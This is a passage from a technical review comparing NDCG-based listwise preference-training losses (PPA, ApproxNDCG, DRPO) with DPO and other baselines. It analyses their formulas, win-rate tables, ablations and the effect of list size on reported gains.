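times a constant for the pair, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. DPO has the logarithm of the same quantity. The missing logarithm matters, because DPO pushes harder the further a pair is in the wrong order, whereas PPA pushes hardest at a tie and eases off in both directions. If a pair is in the wrong order by 3 units of implicit reward, DPO applies 95% of its maximum push and PPA only 18%. That should help when the label is wrong and hurt when it is right.

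PPA therefore differs from all-pairs DPO in at least three ways. It accounts for how far apart the labels are, discounts by rank, and caps the penalty for any one mistake. The PPA study includes no pairwise baseline that caps this penalty without using a ranking metric, so a higher win rate for PPA would not by itself show that NDCG was responsible.

### ApproxNDCG

The study also tests ApproxNDCG, an older approximation that smooths each response's rank instead of the sort. The exact rank of a response is 1 plus the number of responses with higher scores. ApproxNDCG replaces the count with a sum of logistic functions:

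rank of j ≈ 1 + Σ σ(α(s_i − s_j)), over all other responses i.

A response that scores far above response j adds nearly 1 to j's rank, one that scores far below adds nearly 0, and one with the same score adds one half. With α set to 1, the responses with scores 9, 5, 2 and 1 get ranks of 1.02, 2.05, 3.22 and 3.71. A higher α brings the ranks closer to whole numbers. The loss applies the usual discount formula to these fractional ranks.

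Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski point out that the logistic function can make the gradient vanish. This looks like a problem at the settings Zhao and colleagues chose, with α at 25 and β usually at 0.1. If two responses' log-ratios differ by 4, the logistic function's input is 10, and its slope there is about 5,500 times smaller than at a tie, so a pair that far out of order gets almost no correction. Zhao and colleagues selected this α by experiment, though, so the smaller values they tried were presumably no better.

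### The ListUltraFeedback data

Zhao and colleagues built their own training set, ListUltraFeedback, starting with nine responses to each prompt. Four came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by various language models, and five came from a fine-tuned Llama3-8B model used in the original work on SimPO, another preference-training method. They labelled the responses with ArmoRM, an open reward model that scores each response between 0 and 1.

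Each list contains eight of the nine responses: the two with the highest scores, the two with the lowest, and four picked at random from the other five. The training set has about 59,900 prompts and the test set 1,968.

In the LiPO study, the policy generated its own training responses after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the PPA study, other models generated them, and one was 16 times the size of the smallest policy, Qwen2-0.5B. Part of any gain over the SFT model therefore probably comes from imitating stronger models. All the baselines used the same data, so this doesn't directly favour PPA, but some losses may work better than others on responses that the policy would rarely generate.

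Most of the baselines train on all eight responses in the same lists. These include all-pairs DPO, DPO with the best response against each of the others, the pairwise hinge loss (SLiC), and ListMLE. All training runs used the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser (AdamW). AdamW largely cancels constant differences in the scale of the loss, so the concern about step sizes in the LiPO comparison matters less here.

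### Results on Qwen2-0.5B

The study's widest comparison used the smallest policy. Two reward models judged the outputs on the 1,968 test prompts: a pair-preference model, which picks the better of two responses, and ArmoRM, which had also labelled the training data. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench (80 questions). All figures are percentage win rates against the SFT model.

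| Loss | Pair-preference | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against each other response | 60.32 | 58.33 | 58.74 | 55.00 |
| All-pairs DPO | 63.82 | 60.54 | 57.23 | 53.13 |
| RankNet | 62.27 | 59.04 | 58.94 | 54.26 |
| SLiC | 63.31 | 60.70 | 61.00 | 53.75 |
| ListMLE | 63.03 | 59.76 | 57.05 | 53.13 |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.46 | 58.59 | 58.16 | 55.94 |
| PPA | 64.25 | 61.36 | 61.64 | 53.44 |

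PPA scores highest on three of the four measures. It beats all-pairs DPO by 0.43 points on the pair-preference judge, or about eight prompts out of 1,968, and by 0.82 points on ArmoRM. Its lead on AlpacaEval is larger, at 4.41 points, but that reflects all-pairs DPO's weak result there more than any benefit from the NDCG loss. SLiC, a pairwise loss that uses neither the label values nor a ranking metric, comes within 0.64 points of PPA on the same benchmark, or about five prompts out of 805.

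On MT-Bench, five of the eight other methods in the study scored higher than PPA, including LambdaRank, the study's name for LiPO-λ. The benchmark is too small for these differences to mean much. Nearly all the scores are consistent with 160 comparisons (80 questions with two turns each), counting ties as half a win. On that basis, PPA scored half a win more than all-pairs DPO and four wins fewer than ApproxNDCG.

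The ApproxNDCG result is harder to reconcile with the view that NDCG itself is what helps. ApproxNDCG targets the same metric as PPA and was trained on the same lists, but it did worse than all-pairs DPO on both reward-model judges. Zhao and colleagues write that both of their NDCG losses outperform the existing baselines, but for ApproxNDCG this is true only on MT-Bench. Their table also gives its average as 59.33, when the four scores average 58.54. The corrected average is just below all-pairs DPO's 58.68 and well below PPA's 60.17. ListMLE also averages less than all-pairs DPO, as it mostly did in the LiPO study.

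The smoothing method therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of metric. This fits the analysis above, in which PPA's early behaviour depends more on label values than on rank discounts.

### Results on Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two larger policies. The last column of the table gives the best score of any method other than PPA. Arena-Hard is another public benchmark, made up of difficult user requests.

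| Policy | Judge or benchmark | All-pairs DPO | PPA | Best method other than PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Pair-preference | 85.34 | 84.98 | RankNet, 85.61 |
| Mistral-7B | ArmoRM | 83.31 | 83.05 | RankNet, 84.22 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 82.79 | 87.54 | RankNet, 86.94 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 61.56 | 67.81 | LambdaRank, 69.06 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Pair-preference | 72.96 | 74.34 | All-pairs DPO, 72.96 |
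| Llama3.1-8B | ArmoRM | 74.39 | 75.58 | SLiC, 75.04 |
| Llama3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 59.64 | 61.32 | LambdaRank, 60.38 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Arena-Hard | 61.64 | 60.17 | All-pairs DPO, 61.64 |

With Mistral-7B, all-pairs DPO is slightly ahead on both reward-model judges, by about seven and five prompts, but PPA is well ahead on the two benchmarks that GPT-4 Turbo judged, by 4.75 points on AlpacaEval and 6.25 on MT-Bench.

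The large AlpacaEval gap again comes mostly from all-pairs DPO's weak score. A simpler scheme, which makes fewer comparisons by pairing only the best response with each of the others, scored 86.69, less than a point below PPA. RankNet scored 86.94 and beat PPA on both reward-model judges.

In its standard form, RankNet applies a logistic loss to every pair in the list, which makes it the same loss as all-pairs DPO when the scores are implicit rewards. Zhao and colleagues list the two as separate methods but give no formula for RankNet, so their version may differ, perhaps by using the labels to set a target probability for each pair. If it does not, two runs of essentially the same loss differ by 4.15 points on AlpacaEval, nearly as much as PPA's lead over all-pairs DPO.

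PPA's results are most consistent on Llama3.1-8B. It scores highest on the first three measures, leading all-pairs DPO by 1.38, 1.19 and 1.68 points and the best other method on each measure by 1.38, 0.54 and 0.94. The second comparison is slightly unfair to PPA, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, but it guards against relying on one weak baseline. On Arena-Hard, all-pairs DPO leads PPA by 1.47 points.

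Win rates are lower for Llama3.1-8B than for Mistral-7B, probably because the opponent was stronger. Zhao and colleagues write that they started from the Instruct versions of both models. Meta had already trained the Instruct version of Llama3.1-8B on preferences. For Mistral-7B, the paper's results table and the 2024 preprint instead name Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

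Across the three policies, PPA beats all-pairs DPO in nine of twelve comparisons and has the highest score in seven. This is reasonable evidence that PPA is competitive with the best losses in the study, but much weaker evidence that it improves on pairwise training in general, because another pairwise loss often comes close to PPA or beats it.

### Changes between the preprint and the final version

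Zhao and colleagues posted the first version of the preprint in October 2024 and a revised version in October 2025. All the win rates for Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B that appear in both versions are identical, so the team seems not to have retrained these models.

Most of the changes in the final version are additions. They include the Llama3.1-8B experiments, RankNet and one more form of DPO as baselines, a small human evaluation, a theoretical argument about why NDCG-based training ranks responses better, and the averages for Qwen2-0.5B, including the incorrect one for ApproxNDCG. LambdaRank has also moved from the pairwise group to the listwise group, with no change in its loss or results, so the number of "listwise" wins depends on the version.

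The final version also dropped an explanation of why ApproxNDCG performed poorly. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged the poor performance and suggested that it came from the vanishing gradient and the accumulation of errors from the method's approximate ranks.

The final version also moves the full Mistral-7B table, in which all-pairs DPO leads PPA on both reward-model judges, from the preprint's main text to the appendix. It replaces the table with Llama3.1-8B results, limited to the three measures on which PPA leads. The Arena-Hard scores and RankNet's results on Mistral-7B appear only in the appendix.

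The added baselines may not be strictly comparable with the older ones. On MT-Bench, every score carried over from the preprint is a whole number of half-wins out of 160. The scores for RankNet on Qwen2-0.5B and for the new form of DPO on Mistral-7B are not, which suggests that ties or failed judgements were counted differently in the later evaluations. If other settings also changed, some of the gap between RankNet and all-pairs DPO could come from the evaluation rather than training.

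## The DRPO study: a new loss and a new score together

PPA changes the loss but still sorts responses by DPO's implicit reward, whereas DRPO changes both the loss and the score. In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) combine a loss called diffNDCG with a new score for responses, the Adaptive Rank Policy Score. They argue that pairwise methods do not optimise win rates directly and often order fewer than 60% of preference pairs correctly.

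By December 2025 the team had revised the preprint, retitled it *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*, and added Min Zhang as an author. The figures below come from the 2024 version and may differ from those in the revision.

### Sorting with partial swaps

A sorting network puts a list in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons. It is not a neural network and has no learned parameters. DRPO uses the odd-even version, which needs K layers for K responses. Each layer compares neighbouring scores and swaps any pair in the wrong order. Odd-numbered layers compare the first score with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Even-numbered layers compare the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on.

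An ordinary swap is all or nothing, so it provides no useful gradient. DRPO replaces it with a partial swap. For neighbouring scores a and b, with a in front, the new scores are

first = (1 − h)·a + h·b
second = h·a + (1 − h)·b.

The fraction h depends on the gap x = b − a. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, close to 1 when b is much larger (an almost complete swap) and close to 0 when a is much larger. While αx is between −0.25 and 0.25, h is αx + 0.5, where α sets the steepness. Outside that range, h is 1 − 1/(16αx) for positive gaps and −1/(16αx) for negative ones. There its slope shrinks in proportion to the inverse square of the gap, much more slowly than the slope of a logistic function. A pair far out of order therefore still gets some correction, and the vanishing gradient that probably hampers ApproxNDCG should be less of a problem.

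Zhou and colleagues illustrate the network with the scores 10, 2, 4 and 8. With α set to 1, the partial swaps give the following results.

| Layer | Places compared | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10, 2, 4, 8 |
| 1 | 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 9.94, 2.06, 7.94, 4.06 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 9.94, 7.88, 2.13, 4.06 |
| 3 | 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 9.88, 7.94, 4.00, 2.19 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 9.88, 7.88, 4.06, 2.19 |

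Each layer is equivalent to multiplying the scores by a matrix, and the product of the four matrices is a soft permutation matrix for the whole sort.

| Rank | Score 10 | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Every row and column of the matrix sums to 1, which makes it "doubly stochastic". This follows from the partial swap, which moves a fraction h of each score and leaves the rest in place, so nothing is lost or counted twice. Multiplying doubly stochastic matrices preserves the property.

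This is the main reason Zhou and colleagues give for preferring a sorting network to NeuralSort. *Adaptive Neural Ranking Framework* (2023) describes NeuralSort's matrix as row-stochastic, meaning that only its rows are sure to add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a matrix overstates the gains and distorts NDCG. The objection is weak against PPA, which corrects the columns with Sinkhorn scaling, although a sorting network doesn't need that extra step.

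The network has its own drawback, because its treatment of ties depends on the order in which the responses are stored. If four responses have equal scores, the one stored first gets 37.5% of first place and 12.5% of last place. NeuralSort would divide every place equally among the four.

### The diffNDCG loss

To compute diffNDCG, DRPO multiplies the soft permutation matrix by the labels, which gives a blended label for each rank. It converts each blended label to a gain and then computes NDCG in the usual way. The loss is the negative of diffNDCG.

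Suppose the responses with scores 10, 8, 4 and 2 have labels of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, so the model ranks the middle two in the wrong order. The exact NDCG is 0.982 and diffNDCG is 0.973. PPA converts the labels to gains before blending them rather than after, but this makes little difference when the labels are between 0 and 1.

### The Adaptive Rank Policy Score

Zhou and colleagues object to DPO's implicit reward because a preferred response can score highly on it and still be unlikely under the policy. Their score starts from the response's log-probability under the policy, divided by its number of tokens. Without the division, longer responses would score lower because each extra token reduces the total.

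The two scores can rank the same pair of responses differently. Take two responses of 50 tokens each. The reference model gives the better one an average log-probability of −1.4 per token and the worse one −1.0. Training moves these to −1.3 and −1.05. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.25, so DPO treats the pair as correctly ordered. But the policy is still more likely to write the worse response, so the new score ranks that response higher, and training with the new score continues to correct the order.

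The full score adds a margin:

s(y) = log π(y|x) / |y| + m·q − w·V_q.

Here |y| is the length in tokens, q is the response's rank, starting from 0 for the best, and m is a fixed amount per rank. V_q is a running average of the per-token log-probability of responses at rank q, and w controls its influence. Zhou and colleagues set w to 1 and use other letters for m and w. The formula makes sense as a margin only if the ranks come from the labels.

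The term m·q looks as if it has the wrong sign, because it gives worse responses a bonus. It works as a handicap. For a response to draw level with one ranked lower, its average log-probability must be higher by

m × (number of places apart) + w × (difference between the two running averages).

The first part makes the required lead grow with distance in the ranking, and the second makes it grow as training succeeds. Suppose m is 0.1 and the policy already gives the best responses, on average, 0.3 more per token than the fourth-best ones. A best response then needs a lead of 0.6 over a fourth-best one to tie with it.

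So diffNDCG in DRPO measures the ranking after the margin is applied, not how well the policy ranks responses by probability. It can be well below 1 for a list that the policy already orders correctly, so some of the training pressure comes from the margin rather than from NDCG.

The new score also drops the reference model, which removes DPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The running averages don't replace that penalty because they move with the policy.

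### Results on dialogue data

The main experiments use the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. Each list has eight responses, two from the original dataset and six from a fine-tuned Qwen1.5 model with 4 billion parameters, so the policies learn partly from a larger model's output, as in the PPA study. A reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, labelled each response with its average probability of beating the others, much as in the LiPO study.

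The two judges were the same reward model and GPT-4. The team asked GPT-4 which of two responses was more "helpful, harmless, and concise". The table gives percentage win rates against the dataset's preferred response, with the ± figures from the paper. PRO and ListNet are older listwise losses, PiRank is an NDCG loss built on NeuralSort, and Fast Soft Sort is another differentiable sorting method.

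| Method | 0.5B, GPT-4 | 0.5B, reward model | 1.8B, GPT-4 | 1.8B, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 28.26 ± 3.40 | 34.96 ± 1.69 | 47.60 ± 3.30 | 57.62 ± 2.02 |
| All-pairs DPO | 33.90 ± 1.04 | 45.70 ± 2.73 | 56.15 ± 1.64 | 66.99 ± 3.19 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 35.65 ± 6.59 | 46.88 ± 2.41 | 55.09 ± 4.69 | 63.67 ± 1.41 |
| PRO | 28.37 ± 3.34 | 34.57 ± 3.04 | 37.59 ± 4.91 | 45.12 ± 2.16 |
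| ListNet | 26.81 ± 3.85 | 36.13 ± 1.50 | 42.74 ± 3.31 | 49.80 ± 1.69 |
| LiPO-λ | 35.59 ± 4.28 | 53.71 ± 2.49 | 62.95 ± 2.58 | 73.63 ± 2.84 |
| NeuralSort | 26.40 ± 4.30 | 35.35 ± 2.49 | 39.94 ± 1.56 | 42.77 ± 5.16 |
| PiRank | 26.08 ± 2.61 | 38.87 ± 2.73 | 50.71 ± 2.39 | 56.64 ± 0.87 |
| Fast Soft Sort | 37.58 ± 5.72 | 51.95 ± 2.10 | 61.90 ± 7.68 | 71.87 ± 3.08 |
| DRPO | 42.80 ± 5.01 | 58.40 ± 2.94 | 69.08 ± 3.33 | 82.61 ± 0.64 |

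DRPO ranks first in every column. With GPT-4 as judge, it beats DPO with one pair per prompt by 14.5 points on the smaller model and 21.5 on the larger. It beats all-pairs DPO by 8.9 and 12.9 points, and LiPO-λ by 7.2 and 6.1. Before preference training, the smaller model had a win rate of 20.3% under GPT-4 and 29.5% under the reward model, and the larger model had 37.4% and 30.7%.

DRPO's lead over LiPO-λ is smaller when the opponent is the SFT model. Under the reward model, the win rates for DRPO and LiPO-λ are 79.88% and 79.10% with the 0.5B model, and 89.06% and 86.33% with the 1.8B model. Nearly all the reward-model scores in the study correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 512, which suggests that the test used 512 prompts. If so, the 0.78-point lead with the smaller model amounts to four prompts.

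### Larger models, images, list size and cost

Zhou and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. DRPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 15.1% for DPO. Without the adjustment, the rates were 19.6%, 18.9% and 12.5%. LiPO-λ achieved most of DRPO's improvement over DPO, and the difference of about one point between LiPO-λ and DRPO could easily be chance with 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, DRPO and DPO both scored 7.3 out of 10 and LiPO-λ scored 7.4.

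A further experiment trained Qwen-VL-Chat, which accepts images as well as text, again on lists of four. DRPO had the best result on all three image benchmarks, by modest margins. It reached 56.19% on MM-Bench, against 54.55% for LiPO-λ and 52.55% for all-pairs DPO. In the same order, the results were 48.6, 47.2 and 46.8 on MM-Vet, and 1,581, 1,559 and 1,548 on the perception part of MME. The study does not separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new score in either of these experiments.

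One set of runs with the 0.5B model compared lists of two, four, six and eight responses. DRPO was ahead at almost every size. Every listwise method also beat DPO at a list size of two. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence for listwise training, but two responses make only one pair, so any advantage at that size must come from something else, such as the shape of the loss, the use of label values, the new score or a different choice of pair. The choice of pair may matter by itself, since DPO's win rate under the reward model was 39.45% on the two-response lists, compared with 34.96% for the DPO baseline in the main results.

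Sorting adds little time or memory to training. In a test on 256 samples with the 0.5B model, computing the loss took an average of 0.264 seconds for DRPO and 0.327 for LiPO-λ, and both used about 24 GB of memory. A bitonic network, which needs fewer comparisons on long lists, took 0.256 seconds.

### Separating the loss from the score

The study's main ablation, on the 0.5B model, removes diffNDCG and the new score separately and together. It replaces diffNDCG with a cross-entropy loss, which compares the soft permutation matrix with the correct one but does not weight mistakes by how much they matter. The win rates, as judged by GPT-4, are as follows.

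| Loss | DPO's implicit reward | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.97 | 33.06 |
| diffNDCG | 38.30 | 42.80 |

Replacing cross-entropy with diffNDCG adds more than 9 points with either score, and the new score adds more than 4 with either loss. But cross-entropy is a weak baseline, about 5 points below all-pairs DPO. The better test of NDCG against pairwise training compares diffNDCG, using DPO's implicit reward, with all-pairs DPO on the same eight responses. Together, the ablation and the main results divide DRPO's gain over DPO into three steps.

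| Change | GPT-4, against preferred response | Reward model, against preferred response | Reward model, against SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair to all pairs of eight responses | +5.64 | +10.74 | +10.54 |
| All-pairs DPO to diffNDCG, same score | +4.40 | +8.21 | +3.72 |
| Implicit reward to new score | +4.50 | +4.49 | +6.44 |
| Total | +14.54 | +23.44 | +20.70 |

The change of loss accounts for between a fifth and a third of the total, depending on the judge and the opponent. The largest step in each column is the move from one pair to eight responses, which requires no new loss. (The sizes of the last two steps could change if the new score came first, but the study has no run of all-pairs DPO with eight responses and the new score.)

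diffNDCG with DPO's implicit reward has no consistent advantage over LiPO-λ. It leads by 2.7 points under GPT-4 and by 0.2 points, or one prompt in 512, under the reward model when the opponent is the preferred response. It trails LiPO-λ by 5.7 points when the opponent is the SFT model. DRPO's clear lead over LiPO-λ on the 0.5B model therefore depends on the new score.

That score helps other losses too. The next table gives win rates before and after Zhou and colleagues replaced the implicit reward with it.

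| Loss | 0.5B, GPT-4 | 0.5B, reward model | 1.8B, GPT-4 | 1.8B, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two responses | 28.68 → 31.80 | 39.45 → 43.55 | 49.26 → 50.43 | 56.25 → 59.57 |
| Fast Soft Sort | 37.58 → 40.69 | 51.95 → 54.49 | 61.90 → 66.14 | 71.87 → 77.92 |
| PiRank | 26.08 → 42.35 | 38.87 → 57.03 | 50.71 → 66.56 | 56.64 → 75.69 |
| diffNDCG (DRPO) | 38.30 → 42.80 | 53.91 → 58.40 | not tested → 69.08 | not tested → 82.61 |

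With the new score, PiRank improves by 16 points or more and, on the smaller model, almost matches DRPO. The paper's own version of this comparison gives DRPO 79.88% instead of 58.40% under the reward model, apparently copied from the next column, which makes DRPO's lead look like 23 points instead of 1.4. With the implicit reward, PiRank had done worse than all-pairs DPO even though it also targets NDCG, possibly because smooth sorting is sensitive to how far apart the scores are. The new score changes their spread, so PiRank's original settings may have been a poor fit for the implicit reward.

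These results also weaken the case for the sorting network. On the 0.5B model, with GPT-4 as the judge, the network with cross-entropy and the implicit reward beats NeuralSort by 2.6 points but trails Fast Soft Sort by 8.6. When all the methods use the new score, DRPO leads PiRank by only 0.5 points on the smaller model and 2.5 on the larger, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

NDCG's particular discount seems to matter little. Zhou and colleagues tried three alternatives on the 0.5B model, replacing the logarithmic discount with 1/√r, 1/r or 1/r², where r is the rank. DRPO's win rates, judged by GPT-4, were 40.53%, 43.37% and 40.37% respectively, compared with 42.80% for the original. All four discounts put extra weight on the top of the list. The study did not try a discount that falls in equal steps, which would have tested whether that emphasis helps at all.

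Only part of DRPO's reported gain can therefore be attributed to NDCG. On the 0.5B model, the evidence supports an improvement of about 4 points over all-pairs DPO as judged by GPT-4, and even that may come from using label values or from the shape of the loss. On the 1.8B model, no run separates the effect of diffNDCG from that of the new score. The study also has no run that combines the new score with LiPO-λ. If the score improved LiPO-λ by 3 points on the 0.5B model, as it did two-response DPO, DRPO's lead over LiPO-λ would fall from 7 points to about 4.

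## List length and the cost of longer lists

The largest step in DRPO's gain over DPO came from training on eight responses instead of two. The PPA study allows the same check on different data because Zhao and colleagues also trained single-pair DPO. All-pairs DPO is again the middle step.

### Separating the list from the loss

With Mistral-7B as the policy and the pair-preference model as the judge, the win rate against the SFT model is 71.90% for single-pair DPO, 85.34% for all-pairs DPO and 84.98% for PPA. The longer list accounts for all of PPA's 13.08-point gain over single-pair DPO, because using all pairs raises DPO's win rate by 13.44 points and switching from all-pairs DPO to PPA lowers it by 0.36 points.

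The split is different for other judges and for the smaller model.

| Policy and judge | Single-pair DPO | One pair to all pairs | All-pairs DPO to PPA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, pair-preference | 71.90 | +13.44 | −0.36 | +13.08 |
| Mistral-7B, ArmoRM | 70.66 | +12.65 | −0.26 | +12.39 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 74.75 | +8.04 | +4.75 | +12.79 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 52.19 | +9.37 | +6.25 | +15.62 |
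| Qwen2-0.5B, pair-preference | 60.75 | +3.07 | +0.43 | +3.50 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, ArmoRM | 56.86 | +3.68 | +0.82 | +4.50 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 57.95 | −0.72 | +4.41 | +3.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, MT-Bench | 52.81 | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.63 |

Under the two reward-model judges, the longer list accounts for more than 80% of the gain with Qwen2-0.5B and all of it with Mistral-7B. On AlpacaEval, the loss accounts for over a third of the gain with Mistral-7B and more than all of it with Qwen2-0.5B, where the extra responses do not seem to have helped all-pairs DPO.

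However, the AlpacaEval split depends on all-pairs DPO's weak scores on that benchmark. If SLiC replaces it as the middle method for Qwen2-0.5B, the first step adds 3.05 points and the second only 0.64. For Mistral-7B, using DPO that pairs the best response with each of the others gives steps of 11.94 and 0.85 points. Choosing a strong pairwise method after seeing the results biases the split towards the list, so the loss's true share on AlpacaEval is probably between these figures and those in the table.

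The 13-point step for Mistral-7B also depends heavily on β. Zhao and colleagues compared each method at its best β, which was 0.01 for single-pair DPO and 0.05 for the rest. The pair-preference win rates at each setting follow.

| β | Single-pair DPO | All-pairs DPO | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.26 | 79.22 | 83.13 |
| 0.05 | 66.44 | 85.34 | 84.98 |
| 0.01 | 71.90 | 72.66 | 73.17 |

At a β of 0.01, the three methods are within 1.3 points of each other. Single-pair DPO was still improving as β fell to the lowest value searched, so a lower value might have narrowed the gap. With Qwen2-0.5B, single-pair DPO scored higher at a β of 0.1 under the pair-preference judge, but at 0.5 under ArmoRM, where its win rate rose from 56.86% to 58.16%. Using the higher figure would cut the list's contribution under ArmoRM from 3.68 points to 2.38.

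It is less clear why the extra responses help. In the 2024 preprint, Zhao and colleagues credited a larger pool of negative examples. They argued that the worst response is a "trivial" negative, and that pairing the best response with a range of others works better. The final version of the paper includes a scheme that tests this explanation by pairing the worst response with each of the other seven. Every pair then has the same trivial negative, yet the scheme scores 82.95% with Mistral-7B under the pair-preference judge, close to the 84.43% from pairing the best response with each of the others. Varied negatives therefore can't be the main reason for the gain.

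Zhao and colleagues conclude in the final version that the number of responses matters more than the number of comparisons. The Mistral-7B results support this, since both schemes with seven comparisons come within 2.4 points of all-pairs DPO, which uses 28. The Qwen2-0.5B results fit the conclusion less well, because pairing the best response with each of the others scores 60.32% under the pair-preference judge, slightly below single-pair DPO and 3.5 points below all-pairs DPO.

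### Win rates by list size

Liu and colleagues tested list size with T5-large on the TL;DR summaries. All-pairs DPO, list-MLE and LiPO-λ all did better with longer lists than with pairs, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. They plot these results without giving the numbers.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen2-0.5B and published the figures. Each cell in the table below gives the win rate under the pair-preference judge, then under ArmoRM. All results use β = 0.1.

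| Loss | 2 responses | 4 responses | 6 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO | 60.75 / 56.86 | 63.26 / 60.90 | 63.03 / 59.50 | 63.82 / 60.54 |
| SLiC | 63.44 / 59.07 | 63.79 / 61.40 | 63.64 / 61.15 | 62.68 / 60.34 |
| ListMLE | 60.14 / 57.01 | 63.57 / 61.23 | 62.78 / 60.92 | 63.03 / 59.76 |
| LiPO-λ | 60.85 / 57.62 | 61.10 / 58.05 | 62.09 / 57.72 | 62.30 / 59.04 |
| ApproxNDCG | 59.73 / 57.72 | 59.65 / 56.45 | 60.70 / 57.32 | 61.46 / 58.59 |
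| PPA | 61.94 / 58.00 | 62.91 / 59.96 | 64.02 / 60.11 | 64.25 / 61.36 |

All-pairs DPO's score under the pair-preference judge rises from 60.75% to 63.82% as lists get longer, and 2.51 of those 3.07 points come from going from two responses to four. ArmoRM scores it highest at four responses.

Under the pair-preference judge, SLiC's score barely changes as the list gets longer. With two responses it scores 63.44%, 2.69 points more than DPO gets from the same pair. That lead is nearly as large as DPO's gain from adding six more responses. One possible reason is that DPO, unlike the hinge loss, keeps widening the gap between the two extremes. With β at 0.05, however, SLiC's score does rise with list length, from 61.00% to 63.31%.

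PPA leads DPO even with only two responses, by 1.19 points under the pair-preference judge and 1.14 under ArmoRM. With eight responses, the lead shrinks to 0.43 and 0.82, so at this β the longer list helped the pairwise loss slightly more than it helped the NDCG loss. With β at 0.05, the two gained about equally. PPA's cap on the penalty for a misordered pair may explain its lead at two responses, where there is only one pair to rank.

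The loss's share of the gain depends on whether the list or the loss is changed first. Of the 3.50 points that separate PPA from single-pair DPO under the pair-preference judge, the loss adds 0.43 (12%) if the list comes first and 1.19 (34%) if the loss comes first.

The table also provides a check on noise, because ListMLE and DPO are mathematically the same loss with two responses, and both used the same pair from each prompt. Their win rates still differ by 0.61 points under the pair-preference judge, more than PPA's lead over all-pairs DPO with eight responses.

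Zhao and colleagues write that PPA consistently outperforms the other methods with more than four responses. This is true under the pair-preference judge with β at 0.1. SLiC and ListMLE both beat PPA with six responses under ArmoRM. With six responses and β at 0.05, PPA scores 61.08% under the pair-preference judge, behind all-pairs DPO at 62.83% and three other loss functions.

At a β of 0.1, the three losses that use only the order of the responses get their highest ArmoRM scores with four responses per list, while the three that use label values get theirs with eight. Longer lists contain more near-ties, so this pattern would be expected if forcing an order on close responses did harm. But it doesn't hold at a β of 0.05, where SLiC does best with eight responses and ApproxNDCG with two.

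### The top-four test

Zhao and colleagues also trained PPA on lists of eight with a version of NDCG that counts only the first four ranks. All eight responses can still affect the metric, because any of them can rank in the top four, but the order of the bottom four no longer matters. The win rate fell from 64.25% to 61.92% under the pair-preference judge and from 61.36% to 59.35% under ArmoRM. These lower win rates are also below those for PPA on lists of four (62.91% and 59.96%) and for all-pairs DPO on lists of eight.

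The model did no better with eight responses to learn from than with four, so the lower ranks must have been contributing something. This suggests that the number of ranks that count matters more than list size, though Zhao and colleagues take the similar results as a sign of the opposite.

Focusing exclusively on the top of the list made the model worse, which is a problem for the usual argument for NDCG. Steeper discounts, which also shift weight towards the top, lowered the pair-preference win rate to 62.78% (1/rank) and 62.47% (1/rank²). A flatter discount (1/√rank) also did worse than the standard one, at 63.16%, so the results don't show that less emphasis on the top is always better.

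### What a longer list contains

The two list-size experiments may have measured different things. Zhao and colleagues made shorter lists by keeping the responses with the highest and lowest labels and drawing the rest at random, so a longer list adds only responses from the middle.

The pair in the table's two-response row consists of the best and worst of the nine labelled responses in ListUltraFeedback, so the row doesn't show what a developer would get from sampling just two responses. The experiment tests only whether it is worth training on more than two responses when nine have already been labelled.

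Random sampling works differently, because in a larger sample the best response is usually better and the worst is usually worse. If quality is normally distributed, the averages are as follows, in standard deviations.

| Responses sampled | Best response, above the mean | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 2.53 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 |

Liu and colleagues sampled their responses from the SFT model and appear to have formed shorter lists at random. If so, their longer lists offered better top responses as well as more comparisons. In the PPA experiment, the top response stays the same as lists get longer. LiPO-λ puts most of its weight on pairs that include the top response, so this difference could explain why it gained the most from longer lists in Liu and colleagues' study but gained less than all-pairs DPO in the PPA study (1.45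 points against 3.07 under the pair-preference judge).

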